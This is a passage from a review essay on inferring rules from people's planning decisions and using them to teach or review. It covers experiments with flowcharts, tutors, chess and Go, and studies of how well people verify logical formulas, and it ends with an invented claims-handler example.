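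The flowchart for the constant setting was harder, so the researchers first taught both groups its terms. The experiment took 51 minutes on average, and the researchers excluded 30 of the 149 recruits from the analysis because they needed four or more attempts at a quiz. The median score with the flowchart was 6.20, and following it perfectly would have earned 7.03 on average. Part of the gain may come from a message that some participants saw when they tried to move after opening fewer than three nodes. It warned them that many people overlook nodes "that the flowchart allows clicking". According to the paper, the control group got this message, but the wording only makes sense for the flowchart group.

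In Experiment 4, the program told people in the comparison group whether their first move led towards the best path. If it didn't, the program corrected them and made them wait. The overall medians differ by almost 6 points, but they pool settings in which the best policy averages about 40, 30 and 9 points, so the difference doesn't show how much the flowchart helped in any one setting. When each setting was tested separately, the flowchart raised scores in the rising and constant settings but not in the falling one (*p* = .94).

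This kind of feedback is also easy to beat, because it is based on reward values that the participant never saw. In the rising setting, someone who follows the flowchart perfectly heads for the first +48 they find, but a different branch may hold another +48 with better nodes on the way to it. This person would be told that they had moved the wrong way in about 24% of the rounds that contain a +48.

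### Following a rule and learning it

Skirzyński and colleagues paid the flowchart groups for following the flowchart and the comparison groups for their scores. The experiments therefore show that people can follow these flowcharts when they are paid to, and that doing so usually earns more points. The experiments do not show whether people would choose to follow a flowchart if they were paid only for their scores.

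The flowchart also stayed available throughout the test. This is the right way to test a decision aid, since a doctor can keep a chart on the desk, but it doesn't show what students would do without the chart, which a teacher would need to know. Skirzyński and colleagues leave the use of flowcharts in teaching to future work.

In their Experiment 2, Becker and colleagues fixed the problem with payment by paying both groups for performance. They presented the written steps as optional advice. Of the 109 people they analysed, 55 saw the advice on every round and 54 never saw it. Everyone did eight rounds of two tasks.

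In the road trip task, participants planned a cheap route to any city with an airport, and looking up a hotel price cost $10. Hotels in most cities cost $30 to $45. Airport hotels cost $260 to $380, except for one that cost $20. The advice was to look up the most distant hotels first and stop after finding the lowest possible price.

In the mortgage task, participants chose among three mortgages, each with one interest rate for the first year, one for the next five years and one for the 25 years after that. They could reveal only three of the nine rates. The cheapest mortgage started at about 2.5% and fell to about 0.5%, while the most expensive rose from about 0.5% to about 2.5%. Someone who compared only the first-year rates would therefore usually pick the most expensive one. The advice was to reveal the long-term rates.

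| Measure (average) | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cheapest mortgage | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Early mortgage lookups spent on long-term rates | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| Road trip score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Early road trip lookups spent on airport cities | 35.1% | 63.8% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The mortgage task makes the advice look especially powerful, because three lookups are exactly enough to reveal all the long-term rates, which nearly always identify the cheapest mortgage. In the road trip task, a harder test, people's lookups agreed with the recommended strategy only 49.8% of the time even with the advice on the screen, compared with 27.9% without it.

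Becker and colleagues could not tell whether people understood why the advice worked or just followed it. Participants who found the $20 hotel in one round looked much further ahead in the next. This might be because success convinced them, but many were probably planning that way already, since only people who check airport cities can find that hotel.

### A tutor that gives feedback on planning

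The tutoring program of Callaway and colleagues corrects each click instead of the final move. It highlights alternatives and imposes a delay proportional to the expected loss. In most of the experiments, participants practised for ten rounds with the tutor, with feedback on their moves, or with no feedback. Then all took the same test without help. On the scale below, 0 is the average score for choosing a path at random, and 100 is the score of the best strategy, or of a good approximation to it in the larger tasks.

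| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, rising setting | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Larger task, planning flights | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Planning flights, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Same task, constant setting | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The first row also shows that feedback on moves did no better than practice alone, so the flowcharts' win over performance feedback may be no more impressive than a win over practice alone. The tutor's advantage over both alternatives lasted for a day, and about the same share of each group returned for the delayed test.

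Much less carried over to the road trip, which looks nothing like the training task. The tutor's group did better than people who had only practised, but not reliably better than those who got feedback on their moves. Nearly everyone in the tutor's group had learned to start from the end nodes, yet on the road trip they looked up an airport hotel first in only 46.3% of rounds. Real-world transfer is probably weaker than in this online experiment, because participants did the two tasks one after the other and the researchers asked them in between how the lesson might apply to planning a trip.

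A written rule can avoid some of this difficulty. Becker and colleagues instructed people to look up "the most distant hotels", whereas the tutor's learners had to notice for themselves that airport cities correspond to end nodes. The two road-trip tasks used different prices and measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

Callaway and colleagues also tested the tutor's two components separately. The test score was 75.8 after practice alone, 77.7 with delays alone, and 71.8 when the better clicks were highlighted without extra delays. Neither component by itself reliably changed the score, but combining them raised it to 87.5. This suggests that information alone may not be enough, though a highlighted node gives a learner less information than a written rule would.

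In a further experiment, people kept using the learned strategy in a new setting where it was not especially effective. Callaway and colleagues think such tutors should not be used outside the laboratory until they teach people to recognise when a strategy applies.

### Comparing the learner's rule with a good one

All these methods start from a good strategy. A rule inferred from the learner's own clicks, the kind of description that Skirzyński and colleagues built Human-Interpret to produce, would let a teacher say exactly where the learner departs from it. For example, suppose a learner's clicks in the rising setting follow this rule:

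*not observed AND end node AND NOT positive value found*

The good rule is the same except that it ends with *NOT best value found*. The learner already starts in the right place, so that doesn't need teaching. The learner stops at +24 or +48, while the good rule stops only at +48. With +24 showing, another end node has a 1/4 chance of holding +48, which would add 24 points, so the next click gains 6 points on average and costs 1. By stopping early, the learner averages about 33.1 points a round instead of 39.7.

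The two rules lead to different choices only when +24 is visible, +48 is not, and at least one end node is still hidden. A good practice problem is therefore a board with one end node already open and showing +24, where the learner's rule is to stop and the good rule is to open another end node. A board showing only −24 would not help, because the learner would continue under either rule.

The same board can test the inferred rule, which is wrong if the learner opens another node. This person may always stop after two clicks, whatever values they reveal. A board already showing two negative values would test that, because someone waiting for a positive value would continue.

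Feedback on this problem should be based on whether the click was a good choice, not on its result. In about 24% of such boards, none of the five hidden end nodes holds +48. The learner then pays for five more clicks, finds nothing better than +24, and may conclude that stopping was right.

Callaway and colleagues' tutor would also catch this mistake. It would make the learner wait 17 to 18 seconds and highlight the five hidden end nodes, but the learner would have to work out that the mistake was stopping at +24. Callaway and colleagues suggest adding an explanation that compares features of the better click, such as "inspects a final outcome", with features of the chosen one, such as "inspects an immediate outcome". Comparing whole rules would extend this idea from a single click to the learner's habit.

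Choosing the boards matters most when a habit rarely affects a round. The two rules in this example disagree in about 48% of ordinary rounds, so choosing boards at most doubles the useful practice. The habit of stopping after two consecutive +24s affects only about 13% of rounds, so ten ordinary rounds would usually include one or two chances to correct it.

The rules can differ without the learner making a mistake. Stopping at +24 is sensible if this learner would rather give up 6 points than make the effort of another click.

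### Choosing practice problems in chess

Chess websites already choose practice problems for millions of people. Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to do this on 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million users of Chess.com. It chooses from 441,113 puzzles on the basis of the player's rating, the puzzles they have tried and how well they did. The reward for each puzzle is

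(share of moves correct) × exp(0.002 × (puzzle rating − player rating)).

Solving a puzzle rated 200 points above the player earns about 1.5, and solving one rated 200 points below earns about 0.67.

Nie and colleagues used past records to estimate how much reward the new policy would have earned. For players rated 100 to 600, the estimate was 57.4, compared with 16.9 for the website's own method, which picks at random from puzzles near the player's level. Above a rating of 1,000, the two methods did not reliably differ. But the reward measures success on hard puzzles at the time, and a player can earn it without improving. No player has yet practised on puzzles chosen by the new policy, and Nie and colleagues say it still needs to be evaluated directly with people.

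The policy could detect a pattern in a player's mistakes from the history of attempts, but it doesn't output a description of the pattern. A player who keeps losing to the same kind of attack would get a different puzzle without learning what the puzzles have in common.

Results from AI tutoring are also mixed on how far its benefits extend. *The causal effects of artificial intelligence use on metacognition* reports more checking, help-seeking and strategy switching after AI tutoring was introduced. The gains were clearest on new problems within the same skill, and weak on new topics and after a delay.

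### Learning from programs that play games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from the neural network of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters and measured what the players learned. They concluded that such teaching is possible even at the highest human level.

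*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of this study, explains how the team decided what to teach. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, chose different moves. This is the same principle as choosing a board on which two rules give different answers. They then looked for candidate concepts, which were patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected.

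To find out which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They trained it on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked how often it chose AlphaZero's move in new positions. It learned more from these examples than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further check removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

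A network can therefore screen lessons before people spend time on them, although people may not benefit from the same lessons as a network. The study selects concepts that human games in general seem to lack, so it does not test whether diagnosing one player's habits would help that player. Four grandmasters are too few to show how well ordinary players would learn.

Professional Go offers a much larger but less controlled example. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 for "tension", or how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. Tension rose over the period and peaked in 2016–2019, just after the program AlphaGo defeated a top professional. Modern professionals are also closer to strong programs on this measure than earlier professionals were.

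However, the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, and the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Higher tension also doesn't mean better play. Random moves produce the highest tension for most of the game, and beginners' games have more tension than masters' games. The study is good evidence that professional style changed, but much weaker evidence that learning from AI improved players' decisions.

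### Which steps have been tested

| Step | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| Infer a rule from people's clicks | tested on groups of rounds, against strategies identified by hand |
| Show people a good rule while they decide | tested in five experiments, with higher scores in four |
| Improve later, unaided planning | tested with feedback on clicks, up to 24 hours later, but without a written rule |
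| Name the condition on which the learner's rule differs | proposed for single clicks, not tested |
| Choose practice problems for the learner | estimated from past chess records, without using a stated rule |

An experiment on the fourth step could give every learner the same good rule and the same amount of practice. Each learner in one group would also see the rules inferred from their own decisions, with the condition that differs from the good rule marked. Learners in a second group would see rules inferred from other learners, presented as their own. The next day, everyone would plan without help. If both groups did equally well, diagnosing each learner would add nothing beyond the benefit of seeing any contrast with the good rule.

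The test should include some rounds in which each click deducts 8 points instead of 1. Continuing after +24 would not be worthwhile in those rounds, so the learner in the worked example would have been right to stop there. Learners would go back to stopping at +24 if they understood the reason for the correction, but would keep clicking if they had only memorised it.

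## Can experts use the rule to review a person's decisions?

People find it easier to judge what a rule permits in a single case than to find faults in the rule as a whole. A supervisor reviewing someone's decisions needs to do both, and also has to work out which parts of the rule reflect the person's own criteria and which are artifacts of the fitting procedure. The supervisor then has to say what the person should do differently.

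### Predicting what the rule does

Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a network playing MsPacman. Participants worked out which action the tree would choose in each of four game states, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper presents the answers, response times and trust ratings as charts and gives no error rate in the text. No comparison group received a different explanation, so even a high trust rating would be hard to interpret.

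The questions don't seem to match the printed tree. They give values such as 6,909.6 for feature 2 and 15,111.7 for feature 12, while the thresholds in the paper's worked example range from 0.81 to 20.08. Even if they did match, a perfect score would only show that people can compare numbers with thresholds. A reader who doesn't know what feature 12 measures can follow the tree but can't judge whether it should use that feature.

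*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared several ways of presenting the same policy. The 231 online participants watched eight-second clips of a simulated self-driving car and chose its next few actions from five options. They answered four questions without help, then again with a description of the car's policy, which was a decision tree three levels deep. Some participants saw the tree itself, while others saw the same content as a paragraph, as simplified and indented text, or as program code.

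People answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the paragraph. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, and their trust did not differ significantly between formats. A reviewer who picks the format that seems most useful may therefore make more mistakes. People with little computing experience did comparatively better with the simplified text. Becker and colleagues' participants did better with written steps than with a flowchart, but they had to carry out a strategy, not predict what someone else would do.

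The tree in this experiment was the car's actual policy, but a distilled rule only approximates a person's decisions. A reviewer can therefore understand the rule fully and still mispredict what the person does.

### Finding a missing condition

To notice that a condition is missing, a reviewer has to imagine many cases instead of one and ask what else the rule would permit. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic (STL), which is related to the logic that Human-Interpret uses for its procedures. The 62 participants saw a map for a simple game of capture the flag and a formula that restricted the blue team's routes. They had to decide whether every permitted route would win, some would lose, or no route could satisfy the formula.

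Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who always answered that every route wins would have scored about 50%. When a formula allowed the blue team to lose, participants gave more wrong answers than right ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. A supervisor who did the same would approve the rule after checking only that it leads to sensible decisions in a typical case.

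Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Accuracy rose only weakly with familiarity (a rank correlation of 0.28), and the familiar group was equally confident when right and when wrong. Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none tested the claim on people.

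A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), examined whether people check formulas better when they have to produce examples. The 55 participants gave yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group only read the formulas, while two others had to draw three winning routes before approving a formula, or one losing route before rejecting it. In one of the two drawing groups, the program did not accept any route that broke the formula.

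Accuracy was 62% for reading alone, and 66% and 67% for drawing. Drawing took 36 to 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 for reading, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. When a formula allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They apparently understood the formula well enough to follow it but drew only routes that succeeded. One participant described a more suitable approach, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught. A supervisor could likewise imagine someone who obeys the rule while trying to make the worst possible decision.

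The formulas in these two experiments had 17 to 97 symbols. Human-Interpret's formula for opening end nodes until +48 appears has only four predicates, so it may be easier to check. But longer formulas were not significantly harder in either experiment.

### Judging cases instead of formulas

A computer can find revealing cases for the reviewer. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built PICK, a tool that starts with several candidate formulas and generates cases on which they disagree (*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*). The user accepts or rejects each case, and PICK normally drops a candidate only after two votes against it, so that a single mistake by the user doesn't eliminate it.

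The researchers tested PICK on text patterns and on policies that control who may open or edit a document. Each group had 50 online participants with programming experience. They read a description in English and had to find the candidate that matched it, either by choosing directly from a list or by judging cases.

| Problem | Chose from a list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
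|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Valid times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The improvement is clear for the words, the dates and the accounts, and smaller or less certain for the rest. The dates are most like a review in which every available rule is missing something. Only 26% of people who read the list noticed that no candidate was right, compared with about two thirds of those who judged cases. Thirteen people in the list group said they regularly used such patterns, but none of them solved both the words and the dates.

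Participants who chose a wrong access policy from the list mostly picked one that permitted everything the correct policy did and more, or one that permitted only part of what the correct policy did. A rule with a missing condition permits too much, so people who read the formulas often overlooked the kind of fault a supervisor would look for.

### What clinicians prefer

Studies with clinicians have mostly recorded which models they prefer. *POETREE* (2022) learns decision trees from records of medical decisions, such as when to order a brain scan for a patient who may have Alzheimer's disease. Five practising physicians compared its trees with two other representations, without knowing which one the researchers had developed. All five preferred the trees, which they found closest to the way they eliminate possible diagnoses. They criticised an earlier method's triangular diagram of disease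 states because it hid the usual progression from normal memory through mild impairment to dementia.

That earlier method comes from *Explaining by Imitating* (2023), which also included surveys of clinicians. Its accuracy figures measure how closely the model matches the decisions, not how well clinicians understand it. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (2022), ten doctors and pharmacists rated rule-based treatment policies about as interpretable as the alternatives, but slightly preferred decision trees.

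Other researchers have asked clinicians about explanations for a program's recommendations. Participants in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* preferred trees to probabilities and to descriptions of what would have changed the recommendation. The paper states that further research is needed on whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance. For *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, four intensive-care physicians and four nurses tried explanations that included an if-then sentence and a tree. The physicians had already helped design the system.

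Such opinions matter because clinicians are unlikely to use an explanation they dislike. But Tambwekar and Gombolay's results show why opinions shouldn't replace an error rate.

None of these studies had an expert review a rule learned from one identified person's decisions. The tree for Alzheimer's disease, for example, comes from the records of 1,626 patients and does not describe any particular doctor. We therefore don't know how well a supervisor could use such a rule to review a colleague's decisions.

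### Telling a criterion from an artefact

The trees in *POETREE* also show how fitting can create misleading conditions. During training, each branching point uses a weighted combination of several measurements. To make the tree readable, the method then keeps only the measurement with the largest weight and adjusts the threshold, so a clinician reading the tree cannot tell that the fitted model used several. In the simplest version, this change lowers agreement with the recorded decisions from 77.6% to 74.7% on the Alzheimer's data, and from 79.9% to 75.9% on intensive-care data.

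Another artefact was easier to spot. One tree had a branch for patients whose last scan showed a small hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and below it a branch for patients whose last scan did not show one. No patient can meet both conditions, and the method removes such branches before anyone reads the tree.

A reviewer can catch a contradiction in a rule by logic alone, but most artefacts look plausible. For example, Human-Interpret's rule for opening all the end nodes had probably lost a stopping condition, yet it still made sense. To detect such an omission, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the rule, such as a second fit on different decisions or a list of the decisions that the rule fails to explain. The experiments with readers did not test whether experts can use such evidence well.

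### Proposing a correction

A supervisor who finds a fault still has to state the correction. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic (LTL). According to Siu and colleagues, the participants tended to translate formulas into English well but showed many misconceptions when translating English into formulas.

In *A UNTIL B*, the standard operator doesn't require *A* to become false once *B* is true, though some people are known to assume it does. In Human-Interpret's procedures, a step does end when *B* becomes true. Someone trained in the standard logic could therefore misread a procedure that someone relying on everyday English would read correctly.

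Choosing a formula is easier than writing one. Prasad and colleagues took three problems from earlier studies in which people trained in LTL had written the correct formula in 43% and 44% of attempts. Fifty online participants who weren't assumed to know LTL solved 56% with PICK. PICK gave them an advantage by including the correct formula among the candidates it offered, and most of the difference came from one problem. Even so, a supervisor who can't write a correction may be able to recognise the right one from cases.

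*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method for users who know what behaviour they want but can't write it in temporal logic. They label example sequences as right or wrong and, where they can, answer questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every formula that conflicts with it, which lets the method search among millions of formulas. But one mistaken label could eliminate the correct formula, whereas PICK normally requires a second vote.

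### A review sheet for one person

Suppose that Nadia, an invented claims handler at a car insurer, opens documents in a file before she pays a claim or refers it to an investigator. The software records each document she opens. An analyst distils a rule from her past files, then checks it against her next 100. In those files Nadia makes 250 decisions: she opens 150 documents and stops 100 times. Her supervisor receives this sheet:

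| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | *(not opened AND repair estimate) OR (not opened AND photos AND estimate above €2,000)* |
| In words | Open the repair estimate. If it is above €2,000, open the photos. Then stop. |
| Decisions covered | 240 of 250 (96%); 90 of the 100 files contain no exception |
| Exceptions | In 9 files, she opened the customer's claims history after the photos. In 1 file, she opened the photos after an estimate of €900. |
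| Closest rival rule | Open the photos if the garage is outside the insurer's approved network. This also covers 240 decisions and differs from the rule in only 2 files. |
| Missing concepts | Anything that the photos show |
| Nadia's reply | She checks the claims history when the photos show older damage. |

The coverage figure counts Nadia's own decisions, not simulated ones.

From the rule alone, the supervisor would conclude that Nadia never checks a customer's claims history and so would miss people who claim twice for the same dent. The rule's 96% agreement with her decisions would make this conclusion look safe, since ten exceptions in 250 decisions could easily be slips. The obvious correction would be to make her open the history in every file, which would add 91 lookups per 100 files.

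The exceptions and Nadia's reply lead to a different conclusion. The supervisor can test her reply by looking at the 41 sets of photos she opened. If older damage appears in exactly the nine files where she went on to the claims history, her check is regular, and the rule omits it only because the vocabulary has no predicate for older damage. Her real weakness is that she can't notice older damage in the 59 files where she never opened the photos. The supervisor could look at the photos in some of those files before deciding whether Nadia needs to change anything.

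The rival rule matters because an insurer may want handlers to examine expensive claims more closely but forbid them from treating customers of garages outside its network with more suspicion. In Nadia's files, nearly all the expensive estimates come from such garages, so the two rules almost always agree. They differ on one cheap estimate from an outside garage and one expensive estimate from an approved garage. She opened the photos both times, so each rule is wrong once. The supervisor has no grounds for accusing her of basing her decisions on the garage, or for clearing her, until she has handled more files of these two kinds.

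### Letting the person contest the description

Nadia needs to see the sheet before her supervisor acts on it, because she may be the only person who can name the missing concept. She could also dispute the record, for instance if a colleague had opened documents under her login. The supervisor should then correct the record and fit the rule again, since rewording the old rule would leave the mistake in the data.

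Nadia shouldn't have to read the formula to object to it. The supervisor could show Nadia files on which the two rules differ and ask whether she would open the photos, much as PICK does with its candidates. If her answers conflict with both rules, neither is an adequate description, and the analyst must look for another. Nadia's task is harder than the one Prasad and colleagues set, because she has to predict her own behaviour, while their participants had a written description to compare with each case.

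She may also give the answer company policy requires, as the magistrates in Dhami's study may have done when they ranked their criteria. Her objection and the rule are therefore both claims to test on more files. If she says she looks at the amount and not the garage, the test is whether she opens the photos for expensive estimates from approved garages and leaves them closed for cheap estimates from outside ones.
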